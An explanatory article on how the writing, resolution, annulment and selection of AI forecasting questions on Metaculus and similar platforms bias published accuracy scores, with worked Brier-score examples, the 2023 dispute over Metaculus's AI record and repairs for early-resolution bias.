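# How the choice, resolution and annulment of AI forecasting questions biases measured accuracy

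## How a forecasting question is written, resolved and scored

Forecasting platforms are websites that collect probabilities of future events from the public and later compare them with what happened. On Metaculus, users state probabilities directly, and the site combines them into a "community prediction", a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. Manifold and Polymarket are prediction markets, where users buy and sell shares in an outcome (with play money on Manifold, real money on Polymarket) and the price serves as the probability. All three have questions about AI, such as when a particular model will be released or how models will score on benchmarks, which are standard tests of their abilities.

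Evaluators usually judge these forecasts by averaging their scores on resolved questions. A question resolves when the platform settles it with an outcome, which can be yes, no, a number or a date. Many questions have not resolved, and some never will. The average has a selection bias if a question's chance of being scored is related to the score its forecasts would receive. Whether this bias exists, and in which direction, depends on what happens to questions between proposal and scoring.

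### From proposal to resolution

Metaculus' *When will OpenAI announce GPT-5?* (2023) was written by a user called H559 and was later resolved and scored. According to Metaculus' FAQ, any logged-in user can propose a question, though staff write many of them. Volunteer moderators elected by the community then review the proposal, typically within a week or two. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* ask for resolution criteria that leave little room for discretion, an authoritative public source, and a fallback in case that source stops publishing. Metaculus rejects questions that would take its administrators more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless it considers them important enough. Question writers should also imagine asking a clairvoyant, who should be able to tell whether the criteria had been met. The guidelines include "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied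 by its human creators?" as an example of a question that is hard to settle this way.

Each question has three dates. The GPT-5 question opened for forecasts on 15 March 2023, was due to close on 14 May 2026, and had a scheduled resolution date of 15 May 2026, by which it had to have an answer. Metaculus warns that the listed resolution date is often just a guess and is not binding, so anyone auditing a record should also check the question's wording for a deadline.

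The question drew forecasts from 1,229 people. OpenAI announced the model on 7 August 2025. *OpenAI launches GPT-5, its most powerful AI yet* (Goldman, 2025) is timestamped 1 p.m. Eastern time (17:00 UTC), the same time that Metaculus entered as the outcome. Only the site's administrators can enter an outcome. The last community median was 14 August, a week after the announcement, and the middle half of the probability ran from 30 July to 12 September.

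That was a date question. A binary question has two possible outcomes, yes and no. Metaculus' *Will OpenAI announce a GPT-5 AI model in 2025?* (2025), for example, opened in February 2025, drew 393 forecasters and resolved yes on 8 August. The same announcement settled both questions, so the two results are not independent evidence of skill. A numeric question asks for a quantity. Barnett's *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021) asked for the highest accuracy any AI system would reach by 2025 on a benchmark of competition mathematics problems. The community forecast 0.95 and the result was 0.948. On numeric and date questions, which Metaculus groups as continuous questions, forecasters spread their probability over a range of possible answers instead of giving a single percentage.

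### Scoring rules

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a rule whose score is the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened. If the question is whether a fair die will land on six, a forecaster who honestly answers 17% scores 0.72 on average, while one who answers 5% scores 0.80, so the rule rewards a false answer. Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters cannot improve their expected score by reporting something other than their real belief. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) formally defines this property and shows that the Brier score, the log score and the continuous ranked probability score all have it. It also notes that different proper rules can rank two imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data.

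For binary questions, the Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. An 80% forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25.

The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. An 80% forecast scores ln 0.8 = −0.22 if the event happens and ln 0.2 = −1.61 if it does not. Higher scores are better, and the maximum on a binary question is zero. The rule penalizes confident errors heavily, so a forecaster who says 99% and is wrong scores −4.6, and one who says 99.9% and is wrong scores −6.9. Metaculus publishes two rescaled versions. Its Baseline score gives 0 for a 50% forecast on a binary question and 100 for certainty in the right answer, so an 80% forecast scores +68 if the event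 happens and −132 if it does not. Its Peer score is 100 times the average difference between one forecaster's log score and everyone else's on the same question.

The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, extends the Brier score to questions whose answers are numbers or dates. A forecast spread over a range implies a probability that the answer will fall at or below any given threshold, and the CRPS adds up the Brier scores of these implied forecasts across the range. Lower scores are again better. On the MATH question, a forecaster who put all their probability on 0.95 would have scored 0.95 − 0.948 = 0.002. A forecaster who put half on 0.90 and half on 0.95 would have given a 50% probability at every threshold between the two, and would have scored 0.5² × 0.05 = 0.0125.

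Calibration is a property of many forecasts together. Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, quotes the statistician A. P. Dawid's definition, which is that events given a 30% chance by a well-calibrated forecaster happen 30% of the time in the long run. If 6 of 20 such events happen (30%), calibration at that level is perfect. A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without knowing which events are more likely than others, for example by answering 30% every time when 30% of all questions resolve yes. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, warn that calibration as a metric can penalise useful forecasting.

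Forecasts change while a question is open, so a platform must decide which of them to score. Metaculus averages the score over time. If the community prediction stands at 60% for the first third of a question's life and at 90% for the rest, and the answer is yes, the Brier score is ⅓ × 0.16 + ⅔ × 0.01 = 0.06. Averaging had a large effect on the GPT-5 question. The final median was only one week off, but the community prediction's Baseline score was 7.0, compared with an average of 13 on continuous questions (as of November 2023). The score covers every forecast since March 2023. Metaculus' rules also count as zero the 280 days between the announcement and the scheduled close, about a quarter of the question's planned life. The Peer score was 59.2, so the community prediction did far better than the typical forecaster who contributed to it.

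### From single scores to a track record

Once a question is scored, its score can be included in an average. Metaculus' *Track record improvements* (2018) announced that visitors to the site's public track record could filter questions by date and category. Scores differed noticeably between categories. On cryptocurrency questions, the community's Brier score was above 0.24, hardly better than always forecasting 50%.

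Peter Mühlbacher, Peter Scoblic and Will Aldred of Metaculus analyzed every resolved question in four AI-related categories, 64 binary and 88 continuous. The community prediction's Brier score on the binary questions was 0.207. Its CRPS on the continuous questions was 0.096, compared with 0.172 for a forecast that spreads probability evenly over the range.

The Brier score of 0.207 depends on how hard the questions were as well as how good the forecasters were, so a different mix of questions can change the score even if the forecasters' skill stays the same. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who assigns a probability p to an event can expect a Brier score of p(1 − p), which is worse than 0.207 for any p between about 30% and 70%. In the analysts' simulation, a perfectly calibrated community making the same forecasts would have scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time.

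### Five points at which a question drops out

The largest loss of questions happens before publication, because someone has to think of each question and the moderators have to accept it. This loss is also the least visible, since a question that nobody wrote has no forecast or outcome. Paleka and colleagues note that platform questions lean towards topics that competitive forecasters find interesting. The clairvoyant test and the 15-minute limit exclude other questions, some of them important.

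Other questions are not yet due, meaning their scheduled resolution date has not arrived. Alongside Barnett's MATH question, Metaculus lists one about the best AI score by January 2040 on part of QuALITY, a reading test dataset. Readers can already see the forecasts, but at the end of 2026 the deadline is still thirteen years away.

A platform may also annul a question, which means closing it without scoring the forecasts. Metaculus labels some of these questions "ambiguous", and Manifold labels them "N/A". On the Metaculus question *If GPT-4 is created, when will it be announced?* (Barnett, 2021), the community's median forecast was 21 August 2022. OpenAI announced GPT-4 almost seven months after that date, on 14 March 2023, but Metaculus had already resolved the question as ambiguous on 1 January, so the error was never scored.

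Other questions lose their measure because a benchmark's maintainers retire it or an organisation stops publishing the figure. Metaculus's policy is to look for a functional equivalent. If none exists, the question is usually annulled too, but these cases are worth counting separately because the problem is with the data source, not the wording.

Finally, the analyst decides which questions to include. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* kept 41 binary questions of the form "will this development occur by this date?" and left out four with little bearing on AI timelines, including one about whether a particular bot would win a tournament. Leaving those four out was sensible, but it was still a form of selection. The Metaculus analysts were responding to a claim that the community's Brier score on AI was 0.237, close to chance. They calculated a score of 0.207 and attributed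 the difference to the smaller set of questions behind the higher figure.

### What missing questions do to the average

One equation governs all five cases. Take a full question list: every question in a defined set, with what became of each, including those without a score. Let S be the score a question received or would have received, and let R be 1 if its score entered the record and 0 if not. Then

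measured mean − true mean = Cov(S, R) / P(R = 1)

where P(R = 1) is the share of questions with a score in the record, and Cov(S, R), the covariance, measures whether high scores and presence in the record tend to go together. The proof takes two steps. The measured mean is the average of S × R over the whole list, divided by the average of R. Subtracting the average of S leaves the covariance on top and the share of scored questions underneath.

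Meng (2018) sets out this identity for surveys and administrative data in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*. The identity follows from algebra and holds regardless of why data are missing, provided that the recorded values are correct. Meng also includes the analyst's choice of data in R, so the fifth drop-out point needs no separate treatment.

Suppose 90 of the 100 questions in a set are scored, with a mean Brier score of 0.15, and the other 10 would have averaged 0.40. The true mean is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.175. The covariance between being scored and the Brier score is 0.9 × 0.15 − 0.9 × 0.175 = −0.0225. Dividing by 0.9 gives −0.025, which is the published mean of 0.15 minus the true mean of 0.175. Lower Brier scores are better, so the negative sign means that the published mean overstates the forecasters' accuracy.

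The same error is the share of missing questions times the difference between the recorded average and the average the missing questions would have had: 0.1 × (0.15 − 0.40) = −0.025. If the missing questions would also have averaged 0.15, the error is zero however many there are. If they were easy and would have averaged 0.05, the true mean is 0.14, and the record makes the forecasters look slightly worse than they were. On average, then, missing questions cause no error unless whether a question is missing is related to its score. In any one set, the two may still be related by chance, especially if the set is small.

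Real sets of AI questions can lose far more than a tenth of their questions. Prieto (2023) examined 111 questions on AI progress that the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned from Metaculus in 2019. By June 2023, 69 had resolved unambiguously. With the other 42 missing, the same difference of 0.25 between the two averages would produce an error of 0.095, nearly four times the error from losing a tenth.

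Collecting more questions of the same kind does not reduce this error. With 900 scored questions and 100 missing ones at the same averages, the error is still 0.025, but the usual margin of error shrinks to about a third of its former size, which makes the record look more certain. Meng gives the example of the 2016 US presidential election, where a correlation of only −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it in a survey made estimates from some 2.3 million responses no more accurate than those from a simple random sample of about 400.

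The size of the problem also depends on what is being measured. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) applied Meng's equation state by state to a poll for the 2024 election and found an average correlation well above zero for Trump but very close to zero for Kamala Harris, even though the same people had answered both questions. Similarly, S in a forecasting record can stand for the Brier score, the CRPS or the gap between forecast and outcome that calibration depends on, and missing questions that barely change the average of one may distort the average of another.

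## Listing every question asked and what became of it

An audit starts by fixing which questions belong to the set, before anyone looks at a score. "AI questions" can mean several sets on the same site, and an analyst who has already seen the scores can easily choose the set that suits the conclusion. For example, *Metaculus’ predictions are much better than low-information priors* (Grilo, 2023) reports that the community prediction's Brier score was 0.210 on the 45 binary questions in "AI and Machine Learning", 0.234 on the 46 in "Artificial intelligence" and 0.203 on the 7 in a series called "AI ambiguity".

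A safe definition of which questions to list uses only facts known when a question opens: its platform, topic, type, opening date and scheduled resolution date. For example, the list could cover binary AI questions that opened in 2021 or 2022 and were due by the end of 2025. Listing only AI questions that had resolved by the end of 2025 could bias measured accuracy, because both whether a question has resolved and how its forecasts score can depend on what happened.

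The list also needs a written rule for which questions count as being about AI. The categories that Metaculus counts as AI include questions about laws, company funding, export bans and the popularity of research fields, as well as what AI systems can do. Metaculus warns that a good record across this mixture does not guarantee accuracy on any particular AI question.

Each question in the set then gets one row. The field names below come from Metaculus.

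| Column | Metaculus field | What to enter |
|---|---|---|
| Type | `type` | Binary, numeric or date, and whether the question belongs to a group or a conditional pair |
| Opening date | `open_time` | The day forecasting began |
| Scheduled resolution date | `scheduled_resolve_time` | The listed date, corrected if the question's wording gives a different deadline |
| Actual resolution date | `actual_resolve_time` | The day the platform settled the question, which can be later than the event |
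| Outcome, or reason for having none | `resolution` and `status` | Yes, no, a number or a date; otherwise annulled, overdue or not yet due |
| Forecast at a fixed time | `aggregations` | The community prediction at a moment chosen in advance, with the number of forecasters |

Each row should list one question rather than one web page, since a page can hold several questions. When Metaculus moves a stand-alone question into a group, the group's page replaces the original, but the site still scores each question in the group separately. Conditional pairs need their own label. In these pairs, forecasters estimate how likely an event is if another event happens, and how likely it is if that other event does not. Only one condition can come true, so Metaculus annuls the question with the other condition. An auditor who counts these planned annulments with the rest will greatly overestimate how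 many questions failed.

### What the platforms' data contain

Metaculus supplies its data through an API, which lets programs request records directly. Anyone with an account can get the required access token. The Metaculus documentation lists filters for category, type, status and scheduled resolution date. An auditor can therefore easily find overdue questions by requesting every unresolved question, whether open or closed to forecasts, whose scheduled resolution date has passed.

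Metaculus treats annulment as a kind of resolution, so a count of "resolved" questions can include some that were never scored, and the auditor has to check the outcome of each one. Before April 2023 the site used the label "ambiguous" for both unclear events and badly written questions, so older records do not separate the two. Metaculus also reserves the right to resolve a question again if it finds an error, so each list should carry the date on which the auditor downloaded it.

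Deleted questions are the hardest to recover. The documentation lists statuses for drafts and rejected proposals, which the status filter does not offer, but none for deleted questions. Gaps in the numbering are poor evidence of deletion. *Exploring Metaculus' community predictions* (Grilo, 2023) found 5,335 questions outside groups among the numbers from 1 to 15,000, but the remaining numbers could belong to grouped questions, private questions, drafts or essays. The only reliable way to detect a deletion is to compare the current list with a copy saved earlier.

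A saved copy also protects against changes in how the site sorts its questions. According to Metaculus' *Streamlined, LLM-Enhanced Question Discovery*, the site has replaced its sub-categories with tags that a language model generates. An auditor rebuilding a question set from 2023 needs the question numbers, since the category names may no longer lead to the same questions.

Metaculus keeps each question's community prediction history, so an auditor can look up the forecast on any past date. Only administrators and approved users can download a whole project at once, so others have to collect the histories question by question. Manifold lets anyone request its list of markets through its API without logging in, but warns that the API may change or break at any time.

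No count from 2025 or 2026 seems to divide Metaculus's AI questions into resolved, annulled and open. *Measuring the forecasting accuracy of AI*, by Metaculus, counts about 22,000 questions on the whole platform but doesn't break them down by subject or status. Metaculus has shown that this accounting is not difficult for smaller sets. In a 2025 tournament on many subjects, it asked ten professional forecasters 100 questions. It annulled four and could not match another three with forecasts from the competing bots, which left 93 for comparing the two groups.

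### The 2023 dispute over Metaculus's AI record

A disagreement in 2023 concerned which questions belonged in the list. On 24 March, Grilo reported that the community prediction had a Brier score of 0.237 on AI questions, against 0.126 on all questions, and called the AI figure close to random. That evening, commenters on *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* debated whether such forecasts were "more reliable than chance". Grilo replied there that it was not obvious that people should ignore them.

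The 0.237 figure came from Metaculus's track record page, filtered to the category "Artificial intelligence". Grilo pointed out at the time that other categories also held AI questions. In April, Grilo widened the set to every category with AI in its name. The wider set had 64 resolved binary questions, and the score fell to 0.210.

Metaculus (2023) replied on 30 May with its analysts' score of 0.207, which also covered 64 resolved binary questions from the AI categories. By then the two sides nearly agreed on the number, but they disagreed on whether the narrow category was a fair sample and whether a score of about 0.21 should be called near chance.

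Grilo's April figures show how much the choice of category mattered. The 46 questions in the narrow category averaged 0.234, and all 64 averaged 0.210, so the 18 that the narrow category left out must have averaged about 0.15:

(64 × 0.210 − 46 × 0.234) / 18 ≈ 0.15

Those 18 questions were much easier, or the community was much better at forecasting them. Either way, the forecasters looked less accurate on the narrow category than on the wider set.

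Metaculus also published a score of 0.182 for the "Metaculus Prediction". This aggregate gave more weight to users with good past records and pushed the combined probability away from 50%, because a simple median tends to be too close to 50%. Its score shows how well the best available method did. The public mostly saw the community prediction, so that prediction's score is a better measure of the forecasts people relied on.

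Metaculus noted, in discussing the meaning of "chance", that picking probabilities at random gives an expected Brier score of 0.33, which is worse than always answering 50%. It mainly argued that a perfectly calibrated forecaster could also score 0.207 if the questions were hard.

This argument is sound, but it does not establish that the community was well calibrated. In the analysts' simulation of a calibrated community, more than three quarters of the runs scored better than 0.207, so the real result was somewhat disappointing, though well within the range that chance could produce. The simulation also treated the questions as independent, but real AI questions often depend on the same events. This widens the range of scores that chance could produce and makes 64 questions even weaker evidence for either side.

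The rate at which similar questions have resolved yes is a better baseline than 50%. In Grilo's March data, that rate was 36.5% for binary questions in the narrow category. Answering 36.5% every time would have scored 0.232, slightly better than the community's 0.237, but nobody knew that percentage in advance. In April, Grilo tested a rule that forecasters could have applied at the time: take the earlier resolved questions in the same categories, add one to the number that resolved yes, and divide by the total plus two. This rule scored 0.248 on 56 questions across the AI categories, with groups excluded, and the community's 0.210 was clearly better. Prieto, summarising the exchange that July, accepted that the forecasts beat chance but noted that they were still worse than the site's average.

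Both sides counted only resolved questions, so neither 0.237 nor 0.207 covers all the questions Metaculus had asked. In March 2023, Grilo found 199 questions of all types in the narrow category, excluding those in groups. Of these, 50 (25%) had resolved, compared with 44% for the site as a whole. The average resolution date in the category was 2050, so many of the other 149 were presumably not yet due. Some AI questions on the site were overdue, including up to 40 whose author had promised Charles Dillon, during his 2021 study of the site's AI record, to resolve them.

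A small difference in scores between the resolved and unresolved questions would have mattered more than the whole dispute. If three quarters of a set is missing, and the missing questions would have scored 0.04 worse on average, the true mean is 0.03 worse than the published one, which equals the gap between 0.237 and 0.207. Neither analysis scored the unresolved questions, so we can't tell from them whether those scores would have been better or worse.

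### When to read the forecast

For the last column of the list, the auditor must also choose when to read the community prediction, because its score depends on the timing. Grilo's two analyses give scores for the same narrow category at several times.

| Moment | Questions | Community prediction | Metaculus Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| At resolution | 46 | 0.198 | 0.128 |
| Averaged over the question's life | 46 | 0.234 | 0.175 |
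| 10% of the way through its life | 45 | 0.248 | 0.188 |
| One month before resolution | 40 | 0.205 | 0.142 |
| Six months before resolution | 21 | 0.240 | 0.119 |
| One year before resolution | 13 | 0.254 | 0.107 |

On almost the same questions, the community scored 0.198 at resolution and 0.248 near the start. This 0.05 difference is larger than the 0.03 between the two sides in the dispute. Forecasters look most accurate when scored at resolution, since the answer is often public by then. Scores at resolution were also the default on Metaculus's track record page in 2023, where the community scored 0.092 on all questions.

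The timing may explain a mismatch between the two analyses. Metaculus reported 0.182 for its weighted aggregate and described its scores as averages over each question's life. Grilo calculated that average as 0.160, also on 64 questions. Grilo did get 0.182 for forecasts read a tenth of the way through each question's life, but the match could be a coincidence.

Another problem is that the last three rows of the table cover fewer and fewer questions. Only 13 of the 46 had a forecast a year before resolution. The community's score gets worse further from the outcome, as expected, but the Metaculus Prediction's score improves from 0.142 at one month to 0.107 at one year. Forecasters rarely know more a year ahead than a month ahead, so the change in questions probably explains much of the improvement. Grilo noted that questions that stay open longer resolve yes less often, which makes a low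 Brier score easier to get. An auditor has to score the same questions at every time point to isolate the effect of timing.

Dillon read each forecast a quarter of the way from opening to closing, to avoid the period when the answer becomes obvious. This is much better than reading at resolution, but how long a question stays open can depend on the outcome. Suppose a question is scheduled to run from January 2024 to January 2028. If the event happens after one year and the question closes then, the forecast is read at three months, but if the event never happens, it is read at one year. The auditor would then compare forecasts made with different amounts of information. Using the scheduled closing date solves this, provided the data still include the original schedule.

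Averaging accuracy over the whole time a question is open uses every forecast, but it mixes early guesses with late ones made when the answer was nearly certain. Metaculus limits this by letting moderators move the closing time to an earlier point, when the outcome was still in doubt. Measuring accuracy only at closing works well when a question closes long before it resolves. Prieto used this method for the AI tournament that Open Philanthropy commissioned, where forecasters could not keep updating until the questions resolved.

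For most audits, the simplest choice is to read each forecast a fixed number of days after the question opens, such as 30. The outcome cannot affect the date of the reading, and the interval is the same for every question. A question that resolves within the 30 days has no reading, but it stays on the list with the reason noted. Early forecasts can rest on few people. In Dillon's data, the typical question on Metaculus's separate AI site had 12 predictions a quarter of the way through, compared with 39 for the other AI questions. A second reading, later in the question's scheduled life, shows whether the result depends on the timing of the first.

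The auditor also has to use the same aggregate throughout. Metaculus discontinued the Metaculus Prediction in November 2024, so a record that runs past that date has to use the community prediction. Metaculus had also published "postdictions", which applied its latest algorithm to old questions as if it had existed when they closed. These scored 0.146 on the narrow AI category, better than either live aggregate, but no forecaster or reader could have seen them at the time.

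## Separating out questions that resolved before their deadline

An auditor who compares the scheduled and actual resolution dates in the question list will find that some questions resolved long before they were due, and that most of these resolved yes. "Will X happen by 2030?" can resolve yes as soon as X happens, but it can normally resolve no only after the deadline. At the end of 2026, the record for questions with that deadline therefore includes those that have already resolved yes but normally omits those that will resolve no. Lehmann calls this surprisingly-early bias, though the name is slightly misleading because events that everyone expected to come early also cause it.

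Some questions, such as who will win an election or how many papers on a topic will appear in 2026, can't resolve early because the answer only becomes known at a fixed time. Others are about events that can happen at any time before the deadline, or at one of several times. Most AI milestones are like this, such as a company releasing a model, a system passing a benchmark threshold, or an AI winning a gold medal at the annual International Mathematical Olympiad.

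Questions that ask for a date have the same problem. The GPT-5 question could resolve before its scheduled date only if OpenAI announced the model. If the event doesn't happen within a question's date range, the question stays open until the range ends and then resolves as later than the last date. Metaculus gives the example of a question about the first flight of SpaceX's Super Heavy booster, which resolved as "after 29 March 2022" because no booster had flown by then.

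For a few questions, the answer that can come early is no rather than yes. Metaculus asked whether US unemployment would stay above 5% through November 2021, and the question resolved no early when the rate fell below 5%. A question can also resolve no early because the event has become impossible, for instance if the company involved has closed. The auditor should therefore note which answer can come early on each question.

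### One hundred ten-year questions

Suppose there are 100 independent questions, each asking whether a particular event will happen within ten years. Each event has a true probability of 30%, and the hazard is constant, so an event that has not yet happened has the same chance of happening in each coming year (about 3.5%). A perfect forecaster says 30% on every question.

Each event has a 1 − 0.7^(2/10) = 6.9% chance of happening within two years. After two years about 7 questions have resolved, all of them yes, and the forecaster's Brier score on each is (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, which is nearly twice as good. The calibration looks even worse, because all the resolved events were given a 30% chance and all of them happened.

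The forecasts are sound. Of the 93 questions still pending, about 23 will resolve yes and score 0.49 each, and about 70 will resolve no and score 0.09 each. The expected average score over the full set is 0.21.

Waiting a little longer does not reduce the bias. After five years about 16 questions have resolved, and their average is still 0.49. It stays there until the end of the tenth year, when about 70 questions resolve no at once. On a real platform the deadlines are spread out, so noes from older questions are averaged in with the early yeses and the bias is smaller.

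Ranking forecasters by the early record also puts them in the wrong order. Someone who said 90% on all 100 questions would score a near-perfect 0.01 on the first seven, and 0.57 once every question was due.

Early resolutions can bias the Brier score in either direction. If a calibrated forecaster gives an event probability p, an early yes scores (1 − p)², while the expected score over all such questions is p(1 − p). Early resolutions therefore make the forecaster look less accurate than they are when p is below 50% and more accurate when p is above it.

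Questions about likely events also resolve early more often. If correct ten-year forecasts were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the first questions to resolve would have an average Brier score of about 0.11, against 0.17 for the full set, and the forecasters would look more accurate than they are. In a calibration check, early resolutions always make yes look more frequent than it is, as long as yes is the answer that can come early.

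This is a case of a more general mistake, which is grouping forecasts by what happened. Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, showed that this makes even a calibrated forecaster look biased. In Tichy's supermarket example, every item that sold nothing on a given day had a forecast that was too high, because no sales forecast can be below zero. Similarly, every question that resolved yes had a forecast that was too low, unless the forecaster said 100%.

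Tichy's remedy is to group forecasts by predicted value and compare each group with its outcomes. A calibration chart already does this, but it cannot correct the bias while questions that will resolve "no" are still open, because the outcomes have determined which questions are in each group.

### Two repairs

The simplest fix is to score only questions whose deadlines have passed. In the ten-year example, the auditor waits until the tenth year is over and then scores all 100 questions. Apart from annulled and overdue questions, a question then has the same chance of being in the record whether its answer is yes or no.

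The other fix is to shorten the forecast. The auditor converts each ten-year probability into the probability that the event would have happened in the two years so far, then scores all 100 questions on whether it did. The 7 resolved questions count as yes and the other 93 as no. The perfect forecaster's two-year probability is 6.9%, which gives an expected Brier score of 0.069 × 0.931 = 0.064. The 90% forecaster's is 36.9%, which gives an expected score of 0.154.

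| Record | Says 30% (correct) | Says 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Early resolutions only | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| All 100, restated as two-year forecasts | 0.064 | 0.154 |
| All 100, after ten years | 0.21 | 0.57 |

Both repairs rank the two forecasters correctly. But the 0.064 is not comparable with the 0.21, because it is easier to score well on events with a 7% chance than on events with a 30% chance.

Converting the forecast to a shorter period requires an assumption about timing that the forecaster may not share. Suppose the forecaster expected AI progress to speed up, so that the yearly risk would rise steadily from zero. The same 30% over ten years would then imply only 1.4% over the first two, a fifth of the figure the auditor used. If 7 events happened in those two years, the auditor would conclude that the forecast was right, even though the events came much faster than the forecaster expected.

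Lehmann discusses the same difficulty with the US Geological Survey's 2008 forecasts of the chance of a large earthquake in parts of California over the next 30 years. The forecast gave the area near Ridgecrest a less than 10% chance of an earthquake above magnitude 6.7, but earthquakes of up to magnitude 7.1 struck there in 2019. Scoring these forecasts before 2038 requires an assumption about how the risk was spread over the 30 years, such as that it was constant.

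Lehmann's preferred solution is to ask forecasters when the event will happen. Forecasts on date questions already include this timing, so an auditor can read off the probability that the event would have happened by the audit date. The auditor can also calculate the CRPS only up to that date, even for questions that are still open, because we know whether the event had happened by each date before the audit.

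But waiting until questions are due means ignoring real surprises until then. If 25 of the 100 events had happened after two years, when the forecasts implied about 7, that would be strong evidence that the forecasts predicted the events too late. An auditor who scores only due questions would not see it for another eight years. For a set with many long deadlines, it is worth scoring the due questions and separately comparing how many of the others have resolved with how many the forecasts implied would have.

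### Applying the due-question rule

The rule depends on the scheduled date, so the auditor should never select questions by the actual date. Edits can change the scheduled date, which is another reason to keep saved copies. For example, someone edited the record of RyanBeck's *What will world real GDP growth per capita be in the following years?* (2022), which has a scheduled closing time of 1 January 2123, in March 2025. Downloads from before Metaculus revised its data format use different field names, and Metaculus says programs should replace the old `resolve_time` with `scheduled_resolve_time`.

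An auditor working in September 2025 should have left out the GPT-5 date question because, although it had resolved, its deadline was not until May 2026. Now that the deadline has passed, an auditor should include it, along with every comparable question due by May 2026.

Selecting all questions that resolved in 2025 brings the bias back. The sample includes questions due in 2030 that resolved yes early, and leaves out questions due in 2025 that resolved yes in 2023. These two errors cancel out if the site has opened the same mix of questions at the same rate for many years. But if the site is opening more AI questions each year, newer questions outnumber older ones, and the sample contains too many early yeses.

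Noes can also be recorded late because somebody has to notice that a deadline has passed without anything happening, whereas a yes usually comes with an announcement that prompts someone to ask for the question to be resolved that day. An auditor who downloads the data on 3 January may therefore find last year's yeses entered but many of its noes still unresolved. Metaculus' *Medals FAQ* sets a buffer of 100 days after the end of a scoring period so that late data can arrive, and an audit could use the same buffer.

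### How much early resolutions changed Metaculus's record

Lehmann first measured the bias in a simulation with perfect forecasts. It contained 100,000 independent events, each with a random deadline and its own normal distribution of possible dates. The forecaster knew the distributions and stated the exact probability that each event would happen before its deadline.

Lehmann then took ten snapshots of the record, one after each 10% of the simulated period. In the first nine, events had happened more often than forecast among resolved questions. In the last, when every deadline had passed, the frequencies matched the forecasts almost exactly.

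The real data came from Metaculus in August 2024 and included 435,259 forecasts by 12,795 people on 2,018 binary questions on all subjects. Only 35 of the questions (1.7%) had deadlines that had not yet passed. One asked whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026, which they had done in 2021. Including these 35 questions raised the measured frequency of yes outcomes at a given forecast probability by 1.47 percentage points.

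Lehmann reports that the shift is statistically significant (p < 0.01), but notes that it could not have gone the other way, since all 35 events had happened by definition. The size of the shift is more informative than the significance test. If each question counts once and a third of the due questions resolved yes, adding 35 yeses raises the overall frequency of yes by about 1.2 percentage points. Lehmann's figure is a little higher, possibly because Lehmann counts every forecast, which gives popular questions more weight.

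A shift of 1.47 points is small for most purposes, but the shift for AI questions could be much larger. In Grilo's March 2023 data, the average AI question was not due to resolve until 2050, so a larger share of the resolved AI questions may have resolved early. If 10 of 100 resolved questions are not yet due and all 10 resolved yes, while 30 of the other 90 resolved yes, the measured frequency of yes is 40%, compared with 33% among the questions that are due.

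The bias can also make forecasters who overestimate how often events happen look calibrated, because the extra yeses bring the recorded frequency closer to their forecasts. Any tendency of forecasters to shift their answers towards early dates is a separate effect, which changes the forecasts themselves.

Lehmann says in a footnote that Metaculus adjusts its public track record for the bias, but does not explain how. Metaculus itself describes adjustments only to the scores and rankings of individual users. Its leaderboards cover periods of one, two, five, ten or more years. A question goes into the shortest period that contains its opening and scheduled closing dates, and stays there even if it closes early. To explain why, Metaculus imagines ten five-year questions, each equally likely to resolve yes within a week or no after five years. If five resolve yes in the first week, a forecaster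 who said 99% on all ten looks perfect at that point, but very bad after five years, when the other five resolve no.

The other adjustment, which Metaculus calls score truncation, scores the time between an early resolution and the scheduled close as zero. It is meant to stop forecasters from gaming questions such as "Will a new human land on the Moon before 2030?" Without it, they could forecast nearly 100% at first, when the question can only resolve yes, and lower their forecast towards the end.

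Truncation greatly reduces the effect of early yeses on Metaculus's own scores. A 30% forecast earns a Baseline score of −74 if the answer is yes. If the event happens after one year of a ten-year question, the score becomes −7.4. But the average still omits the pending noes, and truncation does not apply to a Brier score calculated from the forecasts.

Neither rule specifies which questions count towards the averages on the public track record page. An auditor who wants to use a figure from that page can calculate the average with and without the questions that are not yet due, and check which result matches the published figure.

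### Dillon's check on AI questions

Charles Dillon had already run into this problem in his 2021 study of Metaculus's AI questions. Dillon, a volunteer for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, collected 259 questions, 169 from the main site's AI category and 90 from Metaculus's separate AI site. He wanted to know whether Metaculus forecasters expected AI to progress faster or slower than it did.

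Of 41 questions about when an event would happen, 7 had resolved, 6 of them early. Five of those six resolved before the forecast's 25th percentile, the date by which the community had given the event only a one-in-four chance of happening. Dillon recognised that this was weak evidence that progress had been faster than expected, because most of the questions were long-range and only early events could have resolved them yet.

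He therefore looked up how likely the community had thought each of the 41 events was to happen by the time of his study.

| Forecast chance of having resolved by then | Questions | Resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Below 25% | 30 | 3 |
| 25–50% | 4 | 1 |
| 50–75% | 2 | 1 |
| At least 75% | 5 | 2 |

This comparison applies the forecast-shortening repair to real data and reverses the impression, since the events came, if anything, more slowly than the forecasts implied. The community expected between 5.75 and 16 of the 41 questions to have resolved, depending on whether we take the lowest or highest probability in each band. Seven had, which is near the bottom of that range. Of the 11 questions with at least a 25% chance, 4 resolved, while even the lowest probabilities imply 5.75.

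Dillon put little weight on the result because the sample was small and comments on one of the unresolved questions suggested that it should have resolved yes. Counting that question as a yes would bring the total to 5 of 11, which is still below 5.75 but well within what chance could produce.

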